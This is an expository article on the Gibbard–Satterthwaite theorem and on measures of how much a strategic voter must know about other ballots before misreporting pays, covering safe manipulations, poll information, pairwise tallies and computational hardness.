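# Measuring how much a manipulator must know: graded alternatives to strategyproofness and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

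## What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says and leaves open

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. It shows that no reasonable deterministic voting rule with three or more possible winners can rule out strategic voting, such as when someone who prefers a minor party votes for the less bad of the two big ones. The theorem classifies rules only as manipulable or not. Almost every rule that anyone would want to use is manipulable, so this classification cannot separate a rule that a voter can manipulate with a lucky guess from one that a voter can manipulate only after seeing every other ballot. Economists and computer scientists have since built measures that grade rules more finely. Some of these measure how much a participant must know about the others before a lie becomes worth telling.

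### The basic terms

The question also arises in auctions, school admissions and the division of property, so the terms defined here apply beyond voting. A *mechanism*, or *rule*, is a function that takes a report from each participant and returns one outcome. In an election, the report is usually a ranking of the candidates and the outcome is the winner. In an auction, the report is a bid and the outcome is who gets the good and what she pays. A *profile* lists one preference or report for each participant. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, write a profile as (Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ), where Pᵢ is participant i's report and P₋ᵢ is everyone else's reports. This notation is convenient because what follows depends on how much i knows about P₋ᵢ.

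A *manipulation* is a report that differs from the participant's true preferences. It is *profitable* if it gives her a better outcome than truthful reporting for at least one combination of the others' reports that she considers possible. In the classical theory, she considers every combination possible. A report Pᵢ is then profitable if she strictly prefers f(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ) to f(Tᵢ, P₋ᵢ) for some P₋ᵢ, where f is the rule, Tᵢ is her true preference and P₋ᵢ is the others' reports. A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Some papers call such a rule "truthful". A rule is *dictatorial* if one fixed participant always gets her favourite among the possible outcomes, and *onto* if every alternative wins at some profile of reports.

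"Manipulation" is a technical term here and implies no blame. Conitzer and Walsh still give three reasons to be concerned about it in their handbook chapter, *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. A candidate whom most people like may lose because everyone expects her to lose. Poorly informed voters cast less effective ballots than well-informed ones. People also put effort into working out how to lie when they could have spent it on something else.

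### The statement and where it came from

The theorem applies to rules that take a ranking from each voter and pick a single winner without using chance, when voters may hold any ranking. If such a rule is strategyproof and has at least three possible outcomes, it is dictatorial. Any non-dictatorial rule with that many possible outcomes can therefore be manipulated. Only candidates who can win count toward the three, so the theorem still covers a rule for ten candidates of whom only three can ever be elected. Textbooks often assume instead that there are at least three alternatives and that the rule is onto. Others replace onto with *unanimous*, meaning that the rule chooses an alternative that everyone ranks first. For strategyproof rules, being onto and being unanimous are equivalent, as the proof below shows.

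The idea is older than the proof. Dummett and Farquharson (1961), in *Stability in voting*, were mainly after a condition on preferences that makes majority games stable, but along the way they remarked that a voting procedure in which strategic voting never pays seemed unlikely to exist. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, quotes the remark and points out that they proved something similar only for majority games. She also traces a related guess to William Vickrey, who in 1960 had suspected that any rule immune to strategic voting must satisfy the independence condition in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. (Arrow's theorem is about rules that return a ranking for the whole group, and independence requires the group's ordering of two alternatives to depend only on how the voters order those two.)

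In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a general theorem about *game forms*, which are procedures whose outcome depends on people's actions. His theorem covers all game forms that don't involve chance. A strategy is *dominant* for a player if it serves her at least as well as any alternative, no matter what the others do. Gibbard showed that if every player has a dominant strategy for every preference she might hold, and at least three outcomes are possible, then one player is a dictator. Because the actions can be of any kind, a designer can't avoid the problem by replacing rankings with grades or approvals.

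The economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the result independently and by a quite different route. His journal article appeared in 1975, but his discussion paper, *The Existence of a Strategy Proof Voting Procedure*, dates from 1973, the year Gibbard published. Satterthwaite also received his doctorate that year, according to Eichinger's *Mark Allen Satterthwaite* (2009).

### A short proof

Gibbard's proof used Arrow's theorem. Later proofs are direct, and several, including those in *The proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem revisited* (2014), treat two voters first and then add more by induction. Shah's lecture slides, *Voting 2*, give a very short two-voter argument but leave two preliminary steps as homework. Demuynck's *Lecture 2* (2026) works through both kinds of step in full.

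Take a strategyproof, onto rule for two voters and three candidates a, b and c.

A strategyproof rule is *monotonic*, meaning that if *a* wins and one voter changes her ballot but still ranks *a* above every candidate she ranked below it before, *a* still wins. Suppose instead that the winner changed to *b*. If her old ballot ranked *b* above *a*, a voter whose true ranking is the old one would gain by submitting the new one. If her old ballot ranked *a* above *b*, so does the new one, and a voter whose true ranking is the new one would gain by submitting the old one. Both cases contradict strategyproofness.

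A rule is *Pareto optimal* if it never chooses an alternative when every voter prefers the same other alternative to it. Because the rule is onto, any alternative a wins at some profile. If we move a to the top of both ballots there, it still wins by monotonicity. Applying monotonicity again, a wins at every profile where both voters rank it first, so the rule is unanimous. Now suppose b wins at a profile where both voters prefer a to b. If we move a to the top of both ballots, b must still win by monotonicity, because a was already above b and no other alternative has moved above it. This contradicts unanimity, which requires a to win, so the rule is Pareto optimal.

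*One voter controls one candidate.* Suppose voter 1 reports a, b, c and voter 2 reports b, a, c. Both prefer a to c, so c cannot win. Suppose a wins. If voter 2 instead reports b, c, a, then c still cannot win, because both voters rank b above c. Nor can b win, because voter 2 could then have gained by lying at the original profile. So a wins when voter 1 ranks it first and voter 2 ranks it last. By monotonicity, a therefore wins whenever voter 1 ranks it first, whatever voter 2 reports. We say that voter 1 controls a. Had b won at the original profile, the mirror image of this argument would show that voter 2 controls b.

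*Control spreads.* The same reasoning works for any two candidates x and y: either voter 1 controls x or voter 2 controls y. Suppose voter 1 controls a. Then voter 2 can control neither b nor c, since each of them could put a controlled candidate first and both candidates would have to win. Apply the either-or to b and c. Voter 2 does not control c, so voter 1 controls b. Apply it to c and b, and voter 1 controls c as well. Voter 1 is a dictator. If voter 2 had been the one with control at the start, the dictator would be voter 2. ∎

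That last step depends on the third candidate. With only a and b on the ballot, voters 1 and 2 can both control a without conflict, as they do under the rule "elect a unless both voters prefer b", which is strategyproof and has no dictator.

Demuynck extends the result from two voters to n by induction. Requiring voters 1 and 2 to cast identical ballots gives a strategyproof, unanimous rule with one voter fewer, which has a dictator by the induction hypothesis. If the dictator is one of the other voters, she also dictates in the original rule. If the dictator is the combined pair, Demuynck fixes everyone else's ballots and lets voters 1 and 2 vote separately again. By the two-voter result, one of them is the dictator for those ballots. The dictator cannot switch from voter 1 to voter 2 as the others' ballots change, because the voter whose change of ballot caused the switch could exploit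 it.

### What each hypothesis does

Dropping the assumptions one at a time shows which of them a designer could live without.

With two possible outcomes, majority rule is strategyproof because voting for the alternative one likes less can only help it win. Majority rule is also *anonymous*, meaning the outcome does not depend on who cast which ballot. Other rules with two outcomes may lack either property. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) shows that strategyproofness can fail using parity rules, which depend on whether a count is odd or even. Suppose three voters elect a when an odd number of them vote for a, and b otherwise. If one votes for a and two vote for b, then a wins, and either supporter of b can get b elected by voting for a.

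Rules that are not onto include the constant rule, which elects the same candidate every time. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule, since no report affects the outcome. A slightly less trivial example is a majority vote between two pre-selected candidates, which ignores all the other candidates. Dictatorships are strategyproof only because the dictator gets her favourite by reporting truthfully and the other voters' reports have no effect.

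Dropping the assumption that voters may hold any ranking is more promising. Suppose the alternatives lie on a line, like tax rates, and each voter likes an alternative less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The median rule, which orders the voters' favourites and picks the middle one, is then strategyproof. If five voters favour rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent, the outcome is 30. The voter who wants 20 changes nothing by asking for 0, and if she asks for 35 she moves the median to 35, further from what she wants. But Conitzer and Walsh observe that a designer cannot make preferences single-peaked when they are not. Rejecting ballots that break the pattern would force some voters to lie.

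Not every restriction on preferences avoids dictatorship. *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (Panda, Pramanik and Saxena, 2025) discusses a "circular" set of eight of the 24 possible rankings of four alternatives, on which every unanimous and strategyproof rule is still dictatorial. The paper also considers limiting the lies instead of the preferences, so that a voter can only swap two adjacent alternatives in her ranking. When all rankings are allowed, every unanimous rule that resists these swaps is still a dictatorship.

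Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to let the mechanism charge people. Such a mechanism can be onto, non-dictatorial and strategyproof at once, as some auctions are. But this too relies on restricting preferences, since everyone is assumed to prefer paying less.

Voting rules can also use chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, starts from the *random ballot*, which draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then she wants her true favourite at the top. The rule is therefore strategyproof, and it is anonymous. Another scheme draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them using the ballots already cast. Here a lie can change the result only in favour of the alternative the liar likes less.

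A voter's ranking doesn't settle how she compares lotteries. If she ranks a first, b second and c third, she may or may not prefer b for certain to an even chance of a or c. Gibbard therefore calls a random rule strategyproof only if no lie can raise a voter's expected utility, for any utility numbers that fit her ranking. He proves that every such rule is a probability mixture of *unilateral* schemes, in which only one voter's ballot counts, and *duple* schemes, in which only two fixed alternatives can win. If there are at least three alternatives and the rule never gives any chance to an alternative that everyone ranks below another, it must be a mixture of dictatorships, a corollary he credits to Hugo Sonnenschein.

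Such mixtures can leave every voter worse off than necessary. Suppose x is worth 1 to one voter and 0 to another, z is the reverse, and y is a compromise worth 0.9 to both. A random ballot elects x or z with equal probability, so each voter expects 0.5, although electing y would give both 0.9. Gibbard shows that the rule is again a plain dictatorship if no other lottery is ever better for everyone than the one it produces.

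Returning something other than a single winner does not help much either. If a rule returns a set of tied candidates, something still has to break the tie, and one of Gibbard's theorems covers the rule and its tie-break together. For rules that return a full ranking, *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves a counterpart of the 1973 result, using a computer search for the base cases. No such rule can be strategyproof and anonymous and also respect every pairwise preference that all voters share, if there are five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, or four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four.

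### One voter, one profile, one lie

The theorem is hard to escape partly because strategyproofness is so strict. A rule fails it if even one voter, in one profile, can get an outcome she prefers by misreporting her preferences. The definition does not depend on how common such profiles are or whether the voter could ever recognise that she was in one. Vlek notes in her slides that manipulability does not mean people are always in a position to manipulate, and she lists ignorance among the things that may stop them.

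A small example shows how much the definition leaves out. Three voters choose among candidates a, b and c using the *Borda count*, which here gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a last. Ties go to b. Voter 1 prefers b to a and a to c. She considers reporting b, c, a, which keeps her favourite on top and moves its rival a to the bottom.

| The other two ballots | Voter 1 tells the truth: b, a, c | Voter 1 lies: b, c, a |
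|---|---|---|
| a, b, c and a, b, c | a 5, b 4, c 0: a wins | a 4, b 4, c 1: b wins the tie |
| c, a, b and a, c, b | a 4, c 3, b 2: a wins | c 4, a 3, b 2: c wins |

Against the ballots in the top row, the lie gets her the candidate she likes best. Against the other pair it elects the one she likes least, when the truth would have given her second choice. For the theorem, the top row is enough. The Borda count is manipulable, and nothing in the bottom row can change that. The lie is also as small as a lie can be, a swap of two neighbours. (Borda's own answer to his critics, as Shah relates it, was that he had designed the scheme "only for honest men".)

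Now suppose voter 1 knows nothing about how the other two will vote. Each of them can cast any of six rankings, which makes 36 combinations. The lie helps her in three of these, hurts her in five and makes no difference in the other 28. In three of the five bad cases, it changes the winner from b, her favorite, to c, her last choice. A cautious voter would therefore not lie. Neither would a voter who maximizes expected utility and thinks all 36 combinations equally likely, because the lie lowers her expected utility no matter where she values a between b and c.

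The standard definition of strategyproofness does not account for how much a manipulator knows. According to Hartman and colleagues, it implicitly assumes that she either knows everyone else's report or is willing to act as if she did. Much of the work on other barriers to manipulation makes the same assumption. One such barrier is the computational difficulty of finding a successful lie, and in the basic model of it that Conitzer and Walsh describe, the manipulator already knows every other ballot.

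Suppose voter 1 knows only one of the other two ballots, and it ranks a first, b second and c third. Of the six rankings the remaining voter might submit, the lie helps voter 1 under two and hurts her under none, whereas it was a poor gamble when she knew neither ballot. Hartman and colleagues base their measure, the RAT-degree, on this kind of count. It is the number of the others' reports someone must know before a lie can help her and cannot hurt her.

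## How a manipulator's knowledge is modelled

Grading voting rules by what a manipulator must know predates the RAT-degree. In *Comparing Voting Systems*, Nurmi (1987) ranked procedures by the kind of knowledge a voter typically needs to gain from misreporting her preferences. He considered a procedure less vulnerable if it required more detailed knowledge.

### Nurmi's hierarchy and Kelly's objection

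Nurmi ranked *plurality*, which elects the candidate with the most first places, as the most vulnerable. A voter whose favourite is far behind can see from the first-choice totals alone that her vote would help her more if she cast it for another candidate. Next came approval voting, where voters approve as many candidates as they like and a manipulator needs the approval totals. The Borda count and the rules that compare candidates in pairs came third. For these she needs the *pairwise tallies*, the number of voters who prefer one candidate to the other in each pair.

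Nurmi judged three rules that work in rounds to be the least vulnerable. The Hare system, also known as the alternative vote or single transferable vote (STV), repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers that candidate's ballots to their next choice. Coombs's rule removes the candidate with the most last places instead. Plurality with runoff sends the top two candidates to a second round. Nurmi thought a manipulator of these rules typically needs to know the entire profile.

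Nurmi illustrates this idea with an example in a later paper, *Reflections on the Significance of Misrepresenting Preferences*. Eight voters rank A, B, C, five rank C, A, B, and four rank B, C, A. Under plurality with runoff, A and C reach the second round, and C wins nine to eight because B's supporters prefer C to A. If two of A's supporters put B first instead, B replaces C in the runoff and A wins eleven to six. They could not have known from the first-choice totals alone that this would work. If B's supporters had preferred A to C, and C's supporters B to A, the totals would have been the same, but A would have won the honest election and the switch would have elected B.

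Nurmi concluded that procedures differ markedly, and that the finding alone that all of them are manipulable has little practical relevance. Gori (2019), in *Manipulation of social choice functions under incomplete information*, quotes this conclusion with approval but adds that Nurmi never defined his degrees rigorously.

That complaint goes back to Kelly's (1993) *Almost all social choice rules are highly manipulable, but a few aren't*. Kelly objected that nobody had defined how much information a given voter needs to manipulate a given rule at a given profile, or proposed a way to combine these amounts, over all voters and profiles, into one figure for the rule. Without both, no one could prove that a ranking like Nurmi's was correct, or find the lowest vulnerability possible within a class of rules. Kelly instead counted the profiles at which a rule is manipulable.

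The runoff example supports his claim. The two voters who switch do not need to know the entire profile. If they know the first-choice totals and that B's four supporters prefer C to A, they can work out that voting honestly would elect C, their last choice. Switching keeps C out of the runoff, so A or B wins, however C's supporters rank those two. How much a manipulator "typically needs" to know depends on what she wants to be sure of, which Nurmi did not specify. Later measures that do specify it rank some of these rules quite differently.

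### Information sets and safe manipulations

Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, model a manipulator's knowledge as an *information set* E, which contains every combination of the others' ballots that she cannot rule out. E contains one combination if she knows every ballot and all possible combinations if she knows nothing. For voter 1 in the three-voter Borda example, learning one of the other two ballots cut E from 36 combinations to six.

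Let f be the voting rule, T the manipulator's true ranking and L a lie. L is a *safe manipulation* if it meets two conditions:

- for every combination Q in E, she likes f(L, Q) at least as much as f(T, Q);
- for at least one Q in E, she strictly prefers f(L, Q) to f(T, Q).

So the lie never hurts and sometimes helps, over everything she cannot rule out. Conitzer and colleagues call this a *dominating manipulation*.

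The first condition is very demanding. Suppose a plurality voter's favourite has almost no support, but the voter cannot quite rule out a tie for first place between that favourite and another candidate. Voting for a stronger candidate is then not a safe manipulation, however unlikely the tie is. Real voters often abandon hopeless candidates in this situation, so a rule with no safe manipulation deters only voters who refuse any risk of making things worse. Even those voters have a reason to lie when a safe manipulation exists.

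Gori treats what a voter can find out and what it takes to make her lie as separate modelling choices. He describes the condition for lying given above as a sort of total risk aversion. He also points out that if a rule offers no safe manipulation to voters with a certain kind of information, and a voter this cautious lies anyway, she must have found out something more.

Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, use "safe" for protection against a different risk, that of too many or too few like-minded voters telling the same lie. Nurmi's later paper repeats one of their examples, which has four voters, the Borda count and alphabetical tie-breaking. Two voters rank a, b, c, one ranks b, c, a and one ranks c, b, a. If all four are honest, b wins with five points to four for a and three for c. If one of the first two reports a, c, b instead, all three candidates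 have four points and a wins the tie. If both do, their least favourite candidate, c, wins with five points. In a larger example, 17 of 94 voters share a ranking. One lie elects their favourite if between four and eight of them tell it, and their last choice if ten or more do.

In this second sense, a lie is safe if some group of like-minded voters can get a better outcome by telling it than by voting honestly, and no such group can get a worse one. Slinko and White prove that every onto, non-dictatorial rule for three or more alternatives is open to such a lie at some profile. This strengthens the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but it doesn't address the ignorance that information sets describe, because Slinko and White's voter knows everyone's preferences and is unsure only about what her allies will do.

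### What happens when the manipulator learns more

Learning more can turn a bad gamble into a safe manipulation, as it did for voter 1 in the three-voter Borda example when she learned that one of the other ballots was a, b, c. But it never turns a safe manipulation into a lie that might hurt the voter.

To see why, suppose L is a safe manipulation on the information set E. Now let the voter receive finer information, which splits E into smaller sets E₁, …, Eₖ and tells her which of them contains the actual ballots. Since L is a safe manipulation on E, it helps at some combination Q* in E, and Q* belongs to one of the smaller sets, say Eᵣ. L never hurts on Eᵣ, because Eᵣ is part of E. It helps at Q*, which is in Eᵣ. So L is a safe manipulation on Eᵣ. ∎

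Gori proves this for any kind of information about the others' preferences. The conclusion holds for at least one of the smaller sets, but not necessarily for all of them. Suppose voter 1 in the Borda example, who knows the ballot a, b, c, also learns the last ballot. If it is a, b, c or c, a, b, her lie elects b instead of a. If it is one of the other four rankings, the lie changes nothing, so she no longer has a reason to tell it. For the rule as a whole, then, finer information can create opportunities for safe manipulation but cannot remove them all.

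It follows that a rule with no safe manipulation for well-informed voters has none for less informed voters either. Rules can therefore be graded on a scale of increasingly fine information. Once a safe manipulation appears at one point on the scale, one exists at every later point, so the position of the first such point gives a single number that describes the rule. This partly answers Kelly.

It doesn't answer him completely, because many kinds of information are not comparable. Someone who knows every voter's first choice and someone who knows two voters' complete ballots each know something the other doesn't. To get a number, one has to choose a series of levels of information, each more detailed than the last. Gori uses increasingly exact knowledge of the pairwise tallies, and the RAT-degree uses the number of participants whose reports the manipulator knows. A rule that does well on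 one series may do badly on another.

### Full information and none

With full information, E contains a single combination Q, so a lie that helps at Q cannot hurt at any other combination in E. A safe manipulation is therefore a profitable lie against known ballots, and a rule is strategyproof exactly when it allows none. In this case the model reproduces the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Conitzer and colleagues restate in their own terms as Proposition 1.

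By contrast, Conitzer and colleagues give three theorems showing that a manipulator who knows nothing has no safe manipulation under certain rules. The first covers *Condorcet-consistent* rules, which always elect a candidate who beats every other candidate in a pairwise majority contest (a Condorcet winner) if there is one. The second covers the Borda count. The third covers all *positional rules*, which give points by rank and elect the candidate with the most points, as long as n ≥ 6(m − 2), where n is the number of other voters and m the number of candidates. With five candidates, that means at least 18 other voters.

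The Condorcet case has a short proof when n is even. Any lie must reverse at least one pair of candidates, so suppose the manipulator prefers x to y but ranks y above x in her lie. Since she knows nothing, she cannot rule out that all the other voters put x and y in the top two places, half with x first and half with y first. Both candidates then beat everyone else, and her ballot decides between them. The rule elects the Condorcet winner, which is x if she votes honestly but y, whom she likes less, if she lies. Every lie can hurt her in this way, so none is a safe manipulation.

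If n is odd, changing one ballot cannot turn one Condorcet winner directly into another, so the proof needs another step. Assume that the rule is anonymous and that there are at least five other voters. Let all but one of these voters split evenly between x and y as before. Let z be the winner when, of the two remaining ballots (the manipulator's and the last voter's), one is her true ranking T and the other is her lie L. If the last voter casts T, voting honestly elects x and lying elects z. If the last voter casts L, voting honestly elects z and lying elects y. For the lie never to hurt her, the manipulator would have to like z at least as much as x, and y at least as much as z. She would then like y at least as much as x, but she prefers x.

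Some positional rules need a minimum number of voters because a small electorate can make part of a ballot useless. Under the *veto* rule, each voter gives one point to every candidate except the one she ranks last. Suppose there are two voters and four candidates a, b, c and d, and ties go to the earlier letter. Since two voters can veto at most two candidates, d never wins. A voter who prefers b, c, a, d in that order wastes her veto on d if she votes honestly. If she puts a last instead, the outcome is the same when the other voter vetoes a, and better for her when the other voter vetoes b, c or d. She can work this out without knowing anything about the other ballot. The threshold 6(m − 2) is enough to exclude such cases, but the Borda count, which is also positional, needs no minimum.

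These theorems led Conitzer and colleagues to suggest preventing strategic voting by limiting what voters can learn about one another. But hardly anyone votes knowing nothing about the other voters, so how useful this protection is depends on how quickly it disappears as polls, past results and conversations shrink the information set.

### Computational hardness as protection

In an older proposal, from 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that a manipulable rule might be acceptable if finding a successful lie took too much computation. Their basic problem, as Conitzer and Walsh describe it, is to decide whether a manipulator who knows all the other ballots can cast one that makes a given candidate win. If this problem is *NP-hard* for a rule, no algorithm can solve every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the election, unless P = NP, which most computer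 scientists think is false.

For many rules, though, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick found a fast method. The manipulator puts the candidate she wants to elect first. In each following place she puts any remaining candidate who can stand there without overtaking her favourite, and she gives up if there is none. Suppose the other two ballots in the three-voter Borda example are both a, b, c, and voter 1 wants to elect b. She puts b first, which gives b four points. Candidate a already has four, so putting a second would let a win. Putting c second is harmless, so she votes b, c, a, the same lie as before. The method works for every positional rule and for several rules based on pairwise contests, but not for STV, which Bartholdi and Orlin showed to be NP-hard to manipulate in 1991.

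Deciding whether a manipulator has a safe manipulation can be computationally hard when her information is incomplete. Conitzer and colleagues consider a manipulator who knows only some of the pairwise comparisons on each ballot. Her information set contains every way of filling in the rest. For the Borda count, this decision is NP-hard even if she is missing at most four comparisons per ballot, although the method just described solves it quickly if she is missing none.

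Their proof for testing a particular lie encodes exact cover, the problem of deciding, given q items and a list of triples of these items, whether some of the triples together contain every item exactly once. Each item becomes a candidate, and w, c and d are three more. The manipulator ranks w first, c second and d third, and considers swapping c and d. Each triple becomes a ballot that ranks the triple's three items above d, but the manipulator doesn't know how w compares with any of these four candidates. If w is below all four instead of above them, w loses four points and each of the three items gains one. The manipulator knows the remaining ballots completely. They are chosen so that when w is above the four on every uncertain ballot, w leads c by 4q/3 points and c leads each item by one. Candidate d is too far behind to win.

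For c to win, w has to lose 4q/3 points without any item gaining more than one point. This is possible only if w falls below all four candidates on exactly q/3 ballots, and the triples on those ballots contain every item once. Then w, c and all the items are tied, and the tie-break favours c. The manipulator's swap takes a point from c, so w, whom she prefers, wins instead. In every other case c does not win, and the swap does not change the outcome. The swap is therefore a safe manipulation exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

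Conitzer and colleagues prove similar results for several other rules, but plurality and veto remain easy to manipulate with any number of missing comparisons. The difficulty also depends on the manipulator's aim. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2018) studies a manipulator who knows the ballots only in part and wants a particular candidate to win. For a single manipulator of the Borda count, it is easy to check whether some ballot guarantees that candidate's victory however the gaps are filled, but NP-hard to check whether some ballot makes the candidate win for at least one way of filling them.

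These hardness results all concern the worst case. They show that some elections are difficult to manipulate, but Nurmi notes in his later paper that such elections may be extremely rare in practice. *A Quantitative Gibbard Satterthwaite Theorem without Neutrality* (2014) cites research on restricted classes of rules which suggests that manipulation is usually easy on average. Conitzer and colleagues call computational complexity a weak barrier when the manipulator has full information, and their results for missing comparisons are open to the same doubt. That doubt does not apply to the theorems about voters without information. Under the Borda count, a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no safe manipulation, however much computing power she has.

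## What polls and pairwise tallies already reveal

Few voters have seen individual ballots, but most know something about how the others will vote from polls and past results. These summaries can show who is ahead, how many points each candidate has, or how many voters prefer one candidate to another. Each summary defines an information set, which contains every combination of ballots that would have produced it.

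Reijngoud and Endriss (2012), in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, model a poll in which every voter, including the future manipulator, first answers honestly. The pollster publishes a summary of the answers. One voter then reconsiders her ballot, assuming that everyone else will vote as they answered.

A manipulator who receives an empty summary knows nothing about the other votes. For this case, Reijngoud and Endriss correct a theorem of Conitzer and colleagues by showing that a Condorcet-consistent rule can still offer her a safe manipulation when the number of voters is even. Their example has four voters and a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate whom voter 1 ranks last. If voter 1 prefers a to b and b to c, she should report a, c, b. This can get b elected instead of c, and it never makes the outcome worse for her. Nobody would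 adopt such a rule, and the proof in the previous section excludes it by assuming anonymity. Reijngoud and Endriss also show that, under positional rules with m candidates, 2m − 2 voters are enough to rule out a safe manipulation by someone who knows nothing. With five candidates, that means eight voters in all, down from 19.

### When the poll names only the winner

Suppose the poll reveals only the winner, and voter 1 ranks that candidate third or lower. Under a positional rule, swapping her first and second choices moves points from the first to the second and leaves all other scores unchanged. Either the winner stays the same or her second choice wins, which she prefers. If first place earns more points than second, the swap changes the winner for some ballots. Reijngoud and Endriss use this swap to prove that all such positional rules, including plurality and the Borda count, are manipulable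 by a voter who knows only the winner, given at least three candidates and four voters.

In *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information*, Endriss, Obraztsova and colleagues extend the argument to two rules based on pairwise contests. The *Copeland* rule scores each candidate by the number of pairwise contests she wins minus the number she loses. The *Simpson* rule, also called maximin, scores her by the number of voters who prefer her to the rival she does worst against. Swapping the top two candidates on a ballot affects only the contest between them, so it cannot help anyone except the second choice. The argument also works for *k-approval*, which gives one point to each of a voter's top k candidates, as long as at least two candidates on each ballot get no point. In this case, the voter swaps the candidates in places k and k + 1.

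Veto is different because a voter decides only whom to veto. If her last choice won despite her honest veto, moving the veto only adds to that candidate's lead. If someone else won, her last choice may have been one point behind, and moving the veto could elect that candidate. Reijngoud and Endriss prove that, with at least 2m − 2 voters, a voter who knows only the winner cannot safely manipulate veto.

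These results depend on the poll having counted the manipulator's own honest answer. The information sets of Conitzer and colleagues describe only the other voters' ballots, so in their framework "the current winner" most naturally means the winner among the others. This changes the conclusion for plurality. Suppose voter 1 ranks c first, a second and b third, and the poll names b as the winner. If the poll counted her answer, c lost even with her support, and she gives up nothing by voting for a. If the poll covered only the others, c may have tied with b and lost on the tie-break. Her honest vote would then elect c, so voting for a would leave her worse off. The same risk arises whichever rival of her favourite the poll names, so under plurality a voter with this kind of information has no safe manipulation unless the electorate is very small.

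### Scores and majorities

Reijngoud and Endriss generalise the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to more detailed polls. If a poll's summary lets every voter work out who would win for each ballot she might cast, then every onto, non-dictatorial rule with three or more alternatives gives some voter a safe manipulation at some profile. By the original theorem, some voter gains from a lie against some combination of the others' ballots. Her truthful ballot and her lie each produce the same winner against every other combination that fits the summary, so the lie helps her against all of them.

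A poll that publishes every candidate's score has this effect under any positional rule, because the voter can subtract the points she gave and add those of any other ballot. For the same reason, it doesn't matter here whether the poll counted her own answer. Veto therefore loses its immunity to manipulation once the scores are public. A voter who sees that her last choice is too far behind to win can use her veto against a stronger rival of her favourite. Under Copeland and Simpson, the scores reveal the winner, which is already enough information for manipulation.

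A poll could instead publish the *majority graph*, which shows the majority's choice between each pair of candidates but not the margin. This doesn't reveal the plurality winner, and Reijngoud and Endriss find that with ten or more voters, plurality is immune to manipulation by a voter who knows only the majority graph. Endriss and colleagues prove the same for k-approval in large enough electorates, again provided that at least two candidates on each ballot get no point. For plurality, they take any ballots that produce the published graph and add many pairs of ballots that cancel each other out in the pairwise contests, chosen so that the manipulator's favourite beats her last choice by the narrowest possible margin. She cannot rule this case out, so voting for anyone else might elect the candidate she likes least.

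The majority graph is more useful to a manipulator under rules based on pairwise comparisons. Endriss and colleagues show that knowing the graph is enough for a safe manipulation under both Copeland and Borda. It is also enough under Simpson when the number of voters is even, because the manipulator then knows the exact tally of any tied pair. But they find that Simpson allows no safe manipulation at profiles where every candidate loses at least one pairwise contest.

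| Rule | Voter knows the winner | Voter knows all scores | Voter knows the majority graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | manipulable | manipulable | immune |
| k-approval, with at least two candidates unapproved | manipulable | manipulable | immune |
| Veto | immune | manipulable | |
| Borda | manipulable | manipulable | manipulable |
| Copeland | manipulable | manipulable | manipulable |
| Simpson | manipulable | manipulable | manipulable if the number of voters is even |

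The table assumes that the poll counts the manipulator's own answer and that the electorate is not too small. The only evidence for the empty cell is computational. Veselova (2016), in *Does Incomplete Information Reduce Manipulability?*, tested six rules under a range of polls on every profile with three candidates and up to 15 voters. When the poll published the majority graph, the share of manipulable profiles fell to zero for veto, as it did for plurality and STV.

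### More ignorance, more reasons to lie

Veselova calls a profile manipulable if at least one voter has a safe manipulation there, given her information from the poll. Under plurality, Borda, STV and plurality with runoff, the share of manipulable profiles mostly rose as polls became less informative, and it was highest when the poll revealed only the winner. For plurality, she proves that the share approaches 100 per cent as the electorate grows, if all profiles are equally likely. This is because a large random electorate almost always includes a voter who ranks the winner last, and that voter can safely manipulate by voting for her second choice.

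This is compatible with the earlier result that finer information cannot remove all of a rule's safe manipulations, because that result concerns whether any exist, while Veselova counts the profiles at which they occur. A voter who learns only that her last choice won has nothing to lose by misreporting her preferences. If she also learns that the margin was 500 votes, she no longer has a reason to lie. Veselova therefore weights each voter's incentive by the probability that the lie would change the outcome, given what she knows. When the poll names only the winner, this weighted measure for plurality tends to zero as the electorate grows.

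All these lies are safe only if the other voters stay honest. Veselova and Karabekyan, in *Simultaneous manipulation under incomplete information*, consider voters who realise that others may be reacting to the same poll. Suppose c wins a plurality poll and voter 1, who ranks a, b, c, thinks of switching to b. Voters who rank b, a, c have the same reason to switch to a, and if they do, a may need voter 1's honest vote to win. Veselova and Karabekyan prove that, for any number of candidates, voters like these who know only the single winner have no safe manipulation under any positional rule once the electorate is large enough. So the results about winner information describe voters who don't consider how others will react to the poll.

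Strategic responses to polls can also improve the outcome. In simulations with 50 voters and five candidates, Reijngoud and Endriss let plurality voters take turns revising their ballots after each of a series of polls, using a safe manipulation when they had one. These voters elected the Condorcet winner significantly more often than honest voters did when the polls showed scores, but there was no significant difference when the polls showed only the order of the candidates.

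### Exact pairwise tallies

The pairwise tallies add the margins to the majority graph. A manipulator can subtract her own ballot from the tallies, so it again makes no difference whether they include it. The generalised Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies directly to rules whose winner depends only on the tallies. These include Copeland and Simpson, and also Borda, because a candidate's Borda score is the sum of that candidate's tallies against all rivals. Plurality and STV use information that the tallies do not contain, so it is less obvious that the tallies would help someone manipulate those rules.

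Gori proves that no anonymous and Pareto optimal rule for three or more alternatives is immune to a voter who knows the pairwise tallies.

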